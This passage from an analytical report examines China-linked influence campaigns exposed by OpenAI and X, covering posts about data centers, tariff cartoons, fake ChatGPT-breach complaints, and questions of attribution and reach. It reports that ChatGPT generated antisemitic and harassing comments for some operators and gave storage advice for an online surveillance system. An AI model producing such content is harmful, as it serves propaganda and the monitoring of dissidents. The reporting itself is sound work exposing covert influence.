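Other causes matter more in many places. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review supported by Google's philanthropic arm, found that wildfire costs account for about 17% of what California's utilities collect from customers. Repairs after the 2024 winter storms cost an average household served by Central Maine Power about $20 a month, more than the monitor's figure for data centers in PJM. Nationally, home electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose by more than twice the rate of inflation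 in 2025. In 23 states, they were still lower in 2025 than in 2019 after adjusting for inflation.

### The 267% figure

A much larger number often cited in arguments about data centers and bills comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg analysis, which used price data from Grid Status and data center locations from DC Byte. Across tens of thousands of locations, Bloomberg found that costs at some near data centers were as much as 267% higher than five years earlier, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025).

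Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring* reports the 267% increase as the top of the range for wholesale prices, so it does not mean that any household's bill rose by that much. A blog summary, *Bloomberg Finds AI Data Centers Fueling America’s Energy Bill Crisis* (2025), adds that the figure compares prices for a single month.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. Demand for power fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, and PJM's average energy price that year was $21.77 per megawatt-hour, the lowest since the monitor's records began in 1998. By 2025 the average had risen 133%, to $50.73, across the whole region, including areas far from data centers. Futurism reported that Bloomberg had found a 125% rise in Baltimore, which is close to the regional increase, though the two figures may not cover the same months. From 2022, when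 gas was expensive, to 2025, PJM's average price fell by 37%.

According to the blog summary, about three quarters of the locations with the largest increases were within 50 miles of a dense cluster of data centers. This is some evidence of a local effect, but data centers cluster around large cities, where power lines are often congested anyway, and a 50-mile circle includes many other users of electricity. OpenAI did not describe any post that used the 267% figure. The capacity auctions are better evidence for the posts' argument.

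### Accurate news from invented people

A network of fake accounts had spread claims on X that hackers had compromised ChatGPT users' data, and in June OpenAI called those claims "entirely false". It did not say this about the posts on electricity prices. It objected to the operators inserting themselves into a legitimate debate while hiding who they were and what motivated them.

Most of the posts seem to have been right about capacity prices but to have misrepresented who was writing. The false identities don't change how well supported a claim like "Data centers raised capacity prices" is. They matter more for "My bill went up and I can't afford it," which is testimony and has value only if the person and the bill exist. When a fake resident links to a real article, a reader who finds the article sound may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the resident is real too.

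The team behind the accounts could also mislead readers without posting anything false, by choosing news about data centers and ignoring news about gas prices, storm damage or delayed permits for power plants. Real residents share news selectively too, usually because they are angry or haven't heard about the other causes. Readers make some allowance for a neighbor's grievances, but they can't do the same for a client's interests when they don't know one is involved.

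## OpenAI's records of the accounts that wrote about tariffs and technology

Tech and Tariffs, the other cluster OpenAI banned in June, produced mostly opinion, whereas the data center posts made claims about prices that readers could check. Its users had ChatGPT write short comments in English and draw political cartoons, which likely inauthentic accounts then posted on X. In one cartoon, Axios reported, Donald Trump wears American flag pants that say "America First" and swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" into a wall labelled "Global Future". *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, describes another in which Trump saws apart the ladder he is standing on.

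According to OpenAI, the cluster's most distinctive theme was technological competition between the United States and China. The operators wrote about tariffs, rare earths, AI, 5G mobile networks, industrial resilience and "new energy", a Chinese term for renewable power, batteries and electric cars. They argued that the United States wanted to dominate technology and set the rules for everyone else, and that tariffs were one of its tools. The claim about dominance is close to stated US policy, since Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI.

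The users told ChatGPT to draw only Trump and to leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. As CyberScoop pointed out, Xi has used tariffs too, so a cartoon about the trade war could reasonably include both men. Leaving Xi out makes a dispute between two governments look like Trump's doing alone. The users may also have been protecting themselves, because people in China can get into serious trouble for caricatures of Xi. Viewers could not have guessed the instruction from the finished cartoons, since many American cartoonists draw Trump alone.

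Other content accused the United States of isolationism and of hegemonism, a standard term in Chinese diplomacy for bullying by a great power. The two charges are hard to reconcile, since an isolationist country would not try to run the world. The operators also wrote that America backstabs its allies because it values profit over loyalty, which would mean more to people in allied countries than to Americans. They asked for content in Italian and Japanese, and in Traditional Chinese for readers in Taiwan, which relies on American weapons. Although OpenAI's June report is about "AI debates in the US", these operators were also addressing people in several other countries about whether to trust Washington.

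### Chinese-language comments and a monitoring system

The users also generated large batches of comments and articles in Chinese. These favored the Chinese government, attacked the United States and Israel, harassed Chinese dissidents, and repeated antisemitic tropes such as "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". The users often asked for a set number of short, colloquial comments at a time. The South China Morning Post reported that some were meant for the comment sections of Chinese-language articles.

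One user told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China and called the accounts they ran a "water army", the usual Chinese term for groups of accounts that flood a platform with comments.

ChatGPT had refused to write inflammatory attacks on the dissident Li Ying for the data center team. OpenAI mentioned no refusals for the accounts that wrote about tariffs and technology, and it listed the antisemitic tropes and the harassment of dissidents among the content these users generated. Either the model was inconsistent or OpenAI left the refusals out.

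The users also asked ChatGPT to propose an AI system that would monitor public opinion online. It would automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, store logs, download videos for large-scale analysis of their content, and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT answered with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but didn't suggest how to collect it, which is the hard part. Textbooks offer similar advice, so the users probably gained little, but ChatGPT did help with the storage half of a system whose purpose they had described.

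OpenAI's October 2025 report describes similar earlier requests. One user wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms, including X, Facebook and TikTok, for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used either system.

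Monitoring and propaganda are more closely connected than they may seem to an American reader, because a team trying to control online discussion has to know what people are saying before it can drown them out. At an online event that OpenAI (2026) held later in June, Albert Zhang, one of its investigators, recalled that much of the early Spamouflage activity was in Chinese and targeted Chinese citizens who had got around the country's internet controls to talk on Twitter. In Zhang's view, the Chinese government was extending its control of domestic platforms to foreign ones.

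### The complaints about a ChatGPT breach

In late 2025, a separate set of X accounts began posting similar complaints that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's June report, told CyberScoop that the widespread breach they described "never happened".

A much smaller leak did happen around the same time. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) disclosed this on 26 November. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations for some users of OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models. On 19 December OpenAI added that the leak had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. The attacker got no chats, passwords or payment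 details.

A post saying that some ChatGPT users' data had leaked would therefore have been true in a narrow sense. The fake accounts went further by posting personal stories of harm from people who did not exist, but anyone who half remembered the Mixpanel notice may have found those stories easier to believe. OpenAI's June report did not mention Mixpanel and dated the complaints too loosely to show whether the operators were exploiting the leak or had started before it. Although OpenAI is in the best position to know whether a breach occurred, it also has the most to lose from admitting one.

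### How OpenAI connected the two sets of accounts

None of the accounts complaining about a breach appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had no prompts to read. It had to connect the accounts to Tech and Tariffs through their public behavior on X.

OpenAI found that the breach accounts repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts and amplified them. In its example, a ChatGPT user in the cluster generated a post alleging that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks, and accounts that complained about the breach reposted it. A single repost would be weak evidence of a link. But people rarely come across posts from accounts with hardly any followers, and the breach accounts repeatedly found this cluster's posts, so whoever ran them probably knew where to look. OpenAI did not say how many reposts it counted or how many unrelated accounts the breach accounts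 also reposted. If they reposted hundreds of others, the evidence for a link would be much weaker.

On another occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same post, by an unrelated verified user, within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted the post and judged every one of them inauthentic, so the overlap can't be explained by the post being popular with ordinary users. This is the strongest of the links, though OpenAI did not say how many accounts were involved.

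The accounts' creation dates are weaker evidence that the two sets belong together. All the accounts that quoted the post dated from late 2025, and at the time of the breach complaints they had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. Many new accounts on X, including real ones, fit that description. A short history and a lack of followers are also common reasons for suspecting that an account is fake, so they can't be counted again as evidence that two sets of fakes are connected. X appears to have suspended all of these accounts without prompting from OpenAI. That supports the judgement that they were inauthentic, because X can see login data that OpenAI can't. It doesn't show that the accounts were connected, because X may suspend accounts run by unrelated spammers on the same day.

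OpenAI concluded that the two sets were likely part of the same network on X. The reposts and quotes make that conclusion reasonable, but they don't show that the people who asked for the tariff cartoons also wrote the complaints about ChatGPT. Two teams could have shared a pool of accounts or paid the same supplier to spread their posts. Separate teams would explain the absence of ChatGPT text from the complaints, but a single team that avoided using an OpenAI product to draft attacks on OpenAI would explain it equally well.

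There was also a weaker link to "Nine-emdash Line", the China-linked operation in OpenAI's October 2025 report. The X account that posted a Tech and Tariffs cartoon of Trump had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that accounts in the earlier operation had shared. One depicted Marcos taking drugs. The drug video in the earlier operation did not come from OpenAI's models, and the Philippine government had already denounced it as a deepfake or altered footage, so anyone hostile to Marcos could have found it. OpenAI said the overlap was not enough to establish a connection but "reinforces the impression of a nexus of activity on X". An overlap too weak to connect the two operations shouldn't add much to that impression.

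### The argument from timing

To explain why anyone in China would want to smear it, OpenAI wrote that the campaign came amid the escalation over tariffs in October 2025 and, more importantly, after a Communist Party meeting that month. On 10 October, Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods in retaliation for China's curbs on critical mineral exports, according to TribLive's *Trump ratchets up U.S.-China trade war, promising new tariffs* (2025). On 23 October, the party's Central Committee ended its Fourth Plenary Session, where it adopted recommendations for China's next Five-Year Plan that made AI a strategic priority and called for a nationwide "AI+" initiative to speed up its use.

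On 30 October Trump met Xi in South Korea and dropped the 100% tariff before it took effect, as Fox News' *Trump cuts China tariffs after meeting with Xi in South Korea* reported. Two days later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would effectively eliminate its controls on rare earth exports. If the campaign followed the party meeting, it had about a week of escalation before the truce. The operators may well have carried on afterward, since other tariffs remained and a propaganda team doesn't necessarily stop when leaders reach a deal. "Late 2025" could refer to the period of the threat, the truce or both.

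The tariff threat also explains the cartoons better than it explains the complaints about ChatGPT. The party meeting is more relevant to the complaints, but it does little to explain when they began, because China had been calling AI a national priority since at least 2017.

Zhang made a broader case at OpenAI's event. After the October announcement, Zhang said, the team was not surprised to see operations from China trying to interfere in American debates about AI. Distrust of American technology companies would slow the building of AI infrastructure in the United States, which would give China an advantage. This is a plausible motive, and it fits the data center posts well. The best evidence would be a prompt or work report in which the operators mentioned the plan or named OpenAI as a target. The Tech and Tariffs users had ChatGPT edit work reports, but OpenAI quoted nothing like that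 from them.

### The precedent of the rare earth companies

OpenAI compared its experience to the Spamouflage network's 2022 campaign against Lynas and two other rare earth companies. Zhang, who then worked at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, had investigated that campaign too. *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (Zhang, 2022) described accounts that posed mostly as Western women and revived real worries that Malaysian residents had raised in 2019 about the company's refinery, then added false ones. One illustrated the supposed damage with unrelated images of a child near a mine in Guatemala and skin lesions from arsenic poisoning. The operators replied to every tweet that used the hashtag #Lynas and sometimes, by mistake, to tweets that tagged the environmental writer Mark Lynas.

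The timing in that case was much tighter, with the accounts responding to company announcements within weeks. They posted more often after Lynas announced a $120 million Pentagon contract for its Texas plant in June 2022. *Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms* (Siddiqui, 2022) reported that they became more aggressive that month after the other two companies laid out new mining plans. OpenAI has not described anything similar in the complaints about ChatGPT, such as a surge after it launched a product.

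The campaign against Lynas was also persistent. The company was still complaining of attacks after Mandiant exposed the network, according to Mining Weekly's *China-linked bots attacking rare earths producer ‘every day’*.

The precedent makes OpenAI's suspicion more credible. Zhang wrote in 2022 that the network had never before targeted a company for strategic purposes, so a similar claim about OpenAI would have seemed less plausible a few years earlier. The attribution is also stronger now. Siddiqui reported that Mandiant lacked the data to attribute the campaign to a specific actor, but the following year Meta tied Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

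The rare earths precedent can't show who smeared OpenAI, or why. The motive in that case is itself an inference. Zhang wrote that the operation "presumably" sought to harm Lynas's reputation and complicate its expansion. In *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company* (2022), Mandiant also inferred a motive from the companies' challenge to China's market dominance. OpenAI is therefore supporting one inferred motive with another. It is also relying partly on earlier work by Zhang, one of its own investigators. Zhang's experience is a good reason to take the resemblance seriously, but someone who has spent years studying a pattern may be quick to see it again. Mandiant identified the rare earths campaign separately, so the precedent doesn't depend on Zhang.

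A setback for Lynas would have helped China directly, because Lynas was the only significant producer of rare earths outside China. But someone who left ChatGPT over an invented breach would probably switch to Google or Anthropic, so the complaints would serve China's interests mainly if they made people distrust American AI in general.

OpenAI also noted that China's previous Five-Year Plan, published in 2021, had singled out high-end rare earth materials, much as the October recommendations singled out AI. But these plans name many industries, including aircraft engines, medical devices and farm machinery, so almost any advanced foreign manufacturer that Chinese accounts attacked would be in a priority sector. A fairer test would compare how often such accounts attack companies inside and outside those sectors. OpenAI could also publish the dates of the complaints about ChatGPT, so that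 others could check whether the complaints followed OpenAI's announcements as closely as the posts about Lynas followed the Pentagon contract.

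## X's disclosure of a 200,000-account network in August 2026

X announced its findings on the night of 27 August in a post from its Global Government Affairs account, which Nitzberg quoted at length. X's safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations" and identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Within it, the team found 200 accounts posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Some of their posts claimed that AI data centers were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid. Others included AI-generated cartoons of data center operators enriching themselves at the public's expense. X said it suspends accounts that violate its Authenticity policy.

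The 200 accounts made up 0.1% of the farm. X only suspected that the accounts were Chinese, and it said that the posts could manipulate the debate, not that they had. It did not accuse the Chinese government of anything. It also wrote of influence "operations" in the plural, so the 200,000 accounts may have served more than one campaign.

One of several screenshots X attached showed a comic strip titled "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!" Another post promoted an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a news site in PJM's region. The site's owner, David Higgins II, told the Washington Free Beacon (*Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*) that the site had not paid for or authorised the promotion and that he did not know who ran the accounts.

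X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September, according to TNW. It included some of the cartoons, so it probably showed them to far more people than the fake accounts had.

### What X left out

X did not name the accounts or say when they were active. It also published no engagement figures, no evidence that the accounts were Chinese, and no information about who ran them.

X did not describe anything the other 199,800 accounts had posted, which is the largest omission in its disclosure. TechSpot, which miscalculated the number as 198,800, suggested that they might have been criticising US tariffs and technology policy, as OpenAI's other June cluster had. This is a guess, since OpenAI never said how many X accounts that cluster used and X did not mention tariffs.

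Arthur Zhang (2026) notes in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, an Epoch Times article, that Twitter disclosed a Chinese network of about the same size in August 2019. Twitter identified 936 accounts behind an operation against Hong Kong's protest movement, and suspended a spam-heavy network of about 200,000 more before they could become "substantially active". In 2020 it described another operation with 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 meant to amplify them. A Chinese network of 200,000 accounts is therefore not unusual on this platform, and a large part of such a network may do little except repost or stay inactive.

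The Chinese government may also control many more accounts than X disclosed in August. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts created before X restricted new registrations. He said it used accounts to fill X's search results with pornography during political unrest, to keep people in China from finding news of the unrest. If Bier was right and the bot farm came from this pool, the farm made up 2% to 4% of it.

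The other 199,800 accounts don't seem to have promoted the data center posts. The 59 accounts that Linvill found without engagement had no likes, even from other fake accounts. If 1% of the network had liked a post, it would have had about 2,000 likes.

DiResta asked whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign against data centers or one theme in a much larger spam operation. X's figures don't show which, because a search of 200,000 political spam accounts may well find some posts about any prominent American dispute, even one the operators had not prioritized. X did not say whether it had also searched for other subjects, such as immigration or Taiwan, or how many accounts had posted about them.

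### Whether X removed the accounts

News outlets disagreed about what X had done with the accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had suspended them. SC Media's *X uncovers 200,000 Chinese bot accounts*, which drew on TechRadar, repeated this. The Daily Wire's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* said that X had "uncovered and dismantled" the operation. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reported that it was unclear what action, if any, X would take, and that X had not responded to a request for comment.

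X's wording supports Axios. X said that it had "identified" the farm and "found" the 200 accounts within it. It mentioned suspension only in the last sentence, where it said that it suspends accounts that violate its policy. X did not say that it had suspended these accounts, though a reader would naturally infer it. DiResta described the announcement as a takedown but also noted that X had only vaguely implied one.

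Linvill's search provides better evidence of removal for some of the accounts. It covered only suspended accounts, so X must have removed at least some of the 200, probably soon after they posted in January and months before it announced anything. There is no comparable public evidence about the rest of the farm.

### The overlap with OpenAI's June case

Much of what X showed in August was already public. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* reported that the illustrations in X's examples had appeared in OpenAI's June report, and TechSpot counted at least two images that appeared in both. X's screenshots also included #capacityauction, one of the three hashtags OpenAI had listed. TNW reported that Linvill called the two cases "very, very clearly connected". DiResta thought OpenAI had exposed what looked like part of the same network.

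The images are the strongest evidence, since an account that posted one either belonged to the operation or got the picture from it. An unrelated user could have copied a cartoon, but that seems unlikely because almost no one had seen the originals. The rare hashtag also suggests a link to the operation.

Together these matches leave little doubt that X's 200 accounts included some from Data Center Bandwagon. They don't show that all 200 did, because X published only a handful of examples and Linvill searched for only one hashtag. The others may have belonged to the same team, or to another customer of whoever ran the farm. OpenAI and X could settle this by comparing their account lists, but neither has published one.

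The overlap also makes it harder to treat X's announcement as independent confirmation of OpenAI's. X did not explain how it found the accounts. OpenAI had published the pictures and hashtags 11 weeks earlier, so X could have found the accounts by searching for that material, in which case its investigation started from OpenAI's conclusion. If X instead found them through its own login and device data, the two companies reached similar conclusions from different evidence, which would be much more persuasive.

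X added the claim that these accounts belonged to a farm of about 200,000 accounts. OpenAI had described a wider network on X only in connection with Tech and Tariffs, and had not given its size. X could detect such a connection from its login records, but it published no evidence for one.

### Why the August disclosure may describe old activity

Some reports suggested that the campaign was ongoing, though X had not said when the accounts posted. The Washington Free Beacon wrote that a network of fake accounts "is spreading" material against data centers, and Axios' headline also used the present tense.

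The posts with known dates are much older than X's announcement. The ones Linvill found are all from January, which fits OpenAI's dating of its June case. By late August, anyone still running such a campaign would have had plenty of newer stories to share, including the results of a newer PJM capacity auction, protests and moratoriums. X could have illustrated its announcement with recent posts if it had any, but at least two of its examples used images that OpenAI had published in June.

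The campaign may still have continued after January. The operators may have changed hashtags, which would have hidden their later posts from Linvill's search, or moved to accounts that X had not suspended, which the Clemson archive would not contain. X could resolve the question by publishing the dates of the first and last posts from the 200 accounts.

X also did not explain why it waited until August. DiResta found it remarkable that nearly three months had passed since OpenAI's report, because platforms used to talk to one another about such networks. She cites a Washington Post report that X had largely withdrawn from the industry's information-sharing arrangements by early 2024. Another possible explanation is that X's automated systems suspended the accounts as ordinary spam in January, and its staff only later recognised them as part of an influence operation.

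### What OpenAI published in August

On 25 August, two days before X's announcement, OpenAI published a report on covert influence. The report described a Russian operation that promoted a supposed research institute, and it contained no findings about Chinese operations or data centers.

No separate OpenAI report from August on a China-linked operation has come to light. The OpenAI findings that journalists quoted alongside X's announcement date from June. NewsRadio WFLA's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026), published on 28 August, described "recent investigations" by both companies, which could easily have led listeners to think that both sets of findings were new. The OpenAI page it linked to was the report of 10 June. The article quoted Nimmo on the June campaigns and cited Graphika research through a Politico story also dated 10 June.

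OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) is a standalone reprint of the case study in the June report, as stated on the page. It is dated 1 June, nine days before the announcement, so readers could also mistake this page for an earlier or additional discovery.

TechRadar and SC Media made a related mistake when they described OpenAI's case as "similar" to X's. TechRadar took the two cases together to imply that China-linked operators were deliberately experimenting with ways to increase American opposition to AI infrastructure. That inference depends on the cases being separate. If the accounts belonged to the same campaign, as the images suggest, TechRadar counted it twice. Axios correctly dated OpenAI's findings to June but didn't mention the overlap either.

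### How 200 accounts became 200,000

X reported the two figures separately, but its announcement gave the larger one first and then described only what the smaller group had posted. A hurried reader could easily take the larger figure as the number of accounts that had posted that material.

Several headlines on 28 August applied X's claims about 200 accounts to the whole network of 200,000. *X Uncovers a Massive Chinese Bot Farm Pushing Anti-Data Center Propaganda* (Bolt, 2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, attributed the data center message to the whole farm. SC Media's headline described 200,000 accounts "targeting AI debate". The Washington Free Beacon's article quoted both of X's figures accurately, but its subheading warned that a "bot farm" of 200,000 accounts could "manipulate" the American debate, a word X had used about the 200 accounts.

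Other exaggerations concerned the accounts' audience. Berrien wrote that the accounts had pushed "viral claims", and TechRadar's headline said they had posted "to thousands of followers", although its own article noted that X had given no figures for engagement or reach. Linvill's findings contradict Berrien's claim and cast doubt on TechRadar's, at least for the accounts Linvill could find.

Politicians also spread the larger figure. On the night of X's announcement, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, posted that X had uncovered a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts. She added that the division Americans were seeing was "largely manufactured by foreign countries like China". The figure was correct, but she used it to support a claim that X had not made, about the effect of foreign influence on the whole country. Benzinga (2026) reported her post and noted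 that only about 200 of the accounts had taken part in the AI and energy debate.

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah who served on the House Intelligence Committee, rejected X's count of 200. "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000," Stewart told the Deseret News (2026), which had reported X's figures correctly. Stewart may have meant that X had missed most of the Chinese accounts posting about data centers, and X can't see what happens on Facebook or TikTok. But the newspaper quoted no evidence for his estimate, which was a thousand times X's count.

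## How many people saw the posts

The number of accounts in a network and the number of posts they publish are poor guides to how many people saw the posts, because new accounts have few followers.

Reach, the number of real people who saw a post, also differs from engagement. Most people scroll past posts without responding, so a post with little engagement may still have been seen. Fake accounts can supply engagement, so a high count doesn't prove that many people saw the post. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) described a network in which 165 bot accounts spent a year amplifying ten others, one of which got 1,938 reposts and quotes from the bots alone.

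Showing that a post changed anyone's mind is even harder. Someone who likes a cartoon about power bills probably already resented those bills. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess influence rigorously only by comparing how people behaved with how they probably would have behaved without the operation. Nobody has done this for the data center posts. X counted accounts, OpenAI described engagement without giving figures, and Linvill counted posts and checked accounts for engagement. X should also have view counts, which are the closest thing to a measure of reach, but it has not published them.

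OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, classed the harm as "realized, not just potential" on the grounds that the bot farm was posting and influencing narratives. X had reported the posting, but no one had shown that it influenced narratives.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the spread of the posts on a scale devised by Ben Nimmo, who also wrote OpenAI's June report. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, sorts influence operations into six categories by how many platforms and communities their content reaches. A community here is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. The table lists the paper's categories, with examples from a later essay by Nimmo in a collection by Jackson,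 Smith and colleagues (2022).

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet one another but get no retweets from anyone else |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response |
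| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when its content began to spread among influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The guitarist Roger Waters repeating a false claim about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group |
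| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

Nimmo's later essay narrowed the last category a little. A generic threat no longer counts unless the operation seems able to carry it out.

The scale doesn't measure how many people saw a post. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers can be in Category One, because its posts reach only people who already agree with it. Secondary Infektion was usually one category higher, even though it had almost no readers. Nimmo therefore describes the scale as a measure of "potential impact". People have to see a post to be influenced by it, but seeing it may not change their minds. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents the scale as a way to gauge impact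 without measuring changes in behavior, so it is quick to use but can't show whether an operation worked.

### Which campaign OpenAI put in Category One

The Category One rating appears only in the June report's chapter on Tech and Tariffs and in the separate reprint of that chapter, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* quoted the rating as if it covered the whole report. OpenAI gave three reasons for the rating: it had found the activity on only one platform, most of the posts it identified had little or no visible engagement, and no popular authentic account seemed to have spread the false story about a ChatGPT breach.

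The chapter on Data Center Bandwagon has no rating and no section on impact, but the report's introduction and conclusion cover the data center posts. OpenAI wrote that it had found no meaningful breakout beyond the operation's own activity and that neither campaign appeared to have gained much authentic engagement.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the campaigns "a 1 and 2", but did not explain which was which. If Tech and Tariffs was the 1, the data center campaign was the 2. That would fit OpenAI's statement that the data center team's content appeared on multiple platforms, because under Nimmo's definitions an operation that posts on two platforms and gets no response on either is in Category Two. However, all the examples OpenAI published came from X.

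Tech and Tariffs may also belong there. The South China Morning Post reported that the campaign's operators intended to post some of their Chinese comments under articles. If even a few appeared on news sites, the campaign used more than one platform. The difference between the two ratings matters little here, since neither implies an audience.

Nimmo applied his own scale to his own investigation, and OpenAI published too little for anyone else to check the result. But OpenAI wants more data centers built, so a finding that Chinese propaganda had turned Americans against them would have suited the company. This makes its finding that the posts barely spread more credible.

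### Linvill's search for the posts

Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, called the episode a "non-story". He searched the hub's archive for #capacityauction and found the 90 posts from January 2026 and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, probably because X had suspended them early. According to TNW, which reported his findings, the campaign ran for only a few days.

TNW reported two or three posts per account, which doesn't quite fit the other figures, because 90 posts divided among 59 accounts is about 1.5 each. If the search found more than 59 accounts, the average is even lower. The most likely explanation is that "two or three" includes posts without the hashtag. In that case, the 59 accounts made between 118 and 177 posts, and the search missed some of them. Checking this would require Linvill's spreadsheet, which he shared with Business Insider but which is not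 public.

He concluded that "no real humans saw these posts". He may well be right, but he had no view counts, and a lack of engagement shows only that the audience was probably small. If one viewer in 100 would like, repost or answer such a post, 300 views would produce at least one response about 95% of the time, so a lack of any response suggests fewer than 300 views by real people. If only one viewer in 1,000 would respond, the limit is about 3,000. Both response rates are guesses, but even 3,000 views would be tiny for a national campaign.

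X's own announcement received 3.2 million views, more than 1,000 times the larger of those estimates. Views can exceed the number of people who saw a post, since one person can view it several times. X also said in the announcement that the accounts were suspected fakes, so viewers did not see the cartoons in the way the operators had intended, and the announcement does not count as a Category Four breakout for the same reason. X did not state the operation's category, although Nimmo advises investigators in his 2022 essay to do so when they publish, partly to avoid spreading an operation further themselves.

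Exaggerating an operation can help the people behind it. Nimmo told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that before the 2018 US midterms, Russia's Internet Research Agency claimed it had already interfered in them. In fact, it had run perhaps 100 Instagram accounts, which were already gone.

### What the search could have missed

Linvill's search found only part of the group X described. If each of the 59 accounts used the hashtag at least once, other accounts made at most 31 of the posts, so the search found between 59 and 90 accounts. That is 30% to 45% of the 200 accounts X described, assuming they all belonged to that group. The rest of the group may have used other hashtags or none.

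The archive also overrepresents unsuccessful accounts because it contains only suspended ones. An account that X had not caught would have had more time to attract followers. Linvill's result is good evidence about the accounts he found, but weaker evidence about any that X did not suspend.

His search also covered only X, while the data center team had written a detailed plan for Facebook, where AI-made pictures attacking data centers can do well. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI* found many with thousands of likes and hundreds of shares. A University of Alabama sports fan page posted one about a mother and daughter who had turned down $26 million for their farm. Some commenters supported the cause, while others were angry about the use of AI to make propaganda against AI data centers. Nothing connects these pages to the Chinese team, but the response to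 them suggests that the team's problem on X was the lack of an audience, since people on Facebook engaged with AI-made posts on the same subject.

### Twitter's six networks in 2022

Other influence operations have attracted little attention even with far more posts. In October 2022, Twitter shared with researchers the tweets of six networks that had all discussed that year's US midterms. Three of the networks had technical links to China and three to Iran. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues found in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had no likes.

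The data center posts seem to have done even worse. At the 2022 rate, about one post in six would have received a like, so Linvill's 59 accounts should have had at least nine likes between them, but they had none. However, many of the 2022 accounts had been active for months, while X suspended the data center accounts after a few posts. The 84% figure also understates the earlier networks' success, because many of their tweets were retweets, and Twitter credits likes on a retweet to the original post.

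Engagement in 2022 was also very uneven. One network of 16 accounts, with technical links to Iran and Israel, produced 3.5% of the tweets but received about 1.36 million likes. Its most successful account posed as a liberal American, had 24,319 followers and got more than 5,000 engagements on each of several dozen tweets. A pro-Trump persona in one of the China-linked networks had 26,473 followers, but three accounts posing as Floridians in another never got more than 78 likes on a tweet.

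A few accounts can therefore attract most of a network's audience, and a sample of unsuccessful accounts can't rule out a popular one elsewhere in the network. Nor can OpenAI's finding that "most" posts had little or no engagement. X was able to check the figures for all 200 accounts, and would have had good reason to mention a popular post if it had found one.

Like counts can also leave out the most important responses. An account in one of the Iranian networks, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group. It had 2,244 followers, and its most popular tweet got 612 engagements. Yet several progressives it promoted, including the Senate candidate John Fetterman, thanked it, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook. A Washington television station quoted one of its tweets in a news story. If the station believed the account was genuine, the quotation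 was a Category Four breakout.

This matters for data centers because local officials often decide whether they get built. A fake residents' group that won over two county commissioners could have more effect than a cartoon with 100,000 views. No one has reported that the accounts in the OpenAI and X disclosures did anything like this.

### Whether unseen posts can matter later

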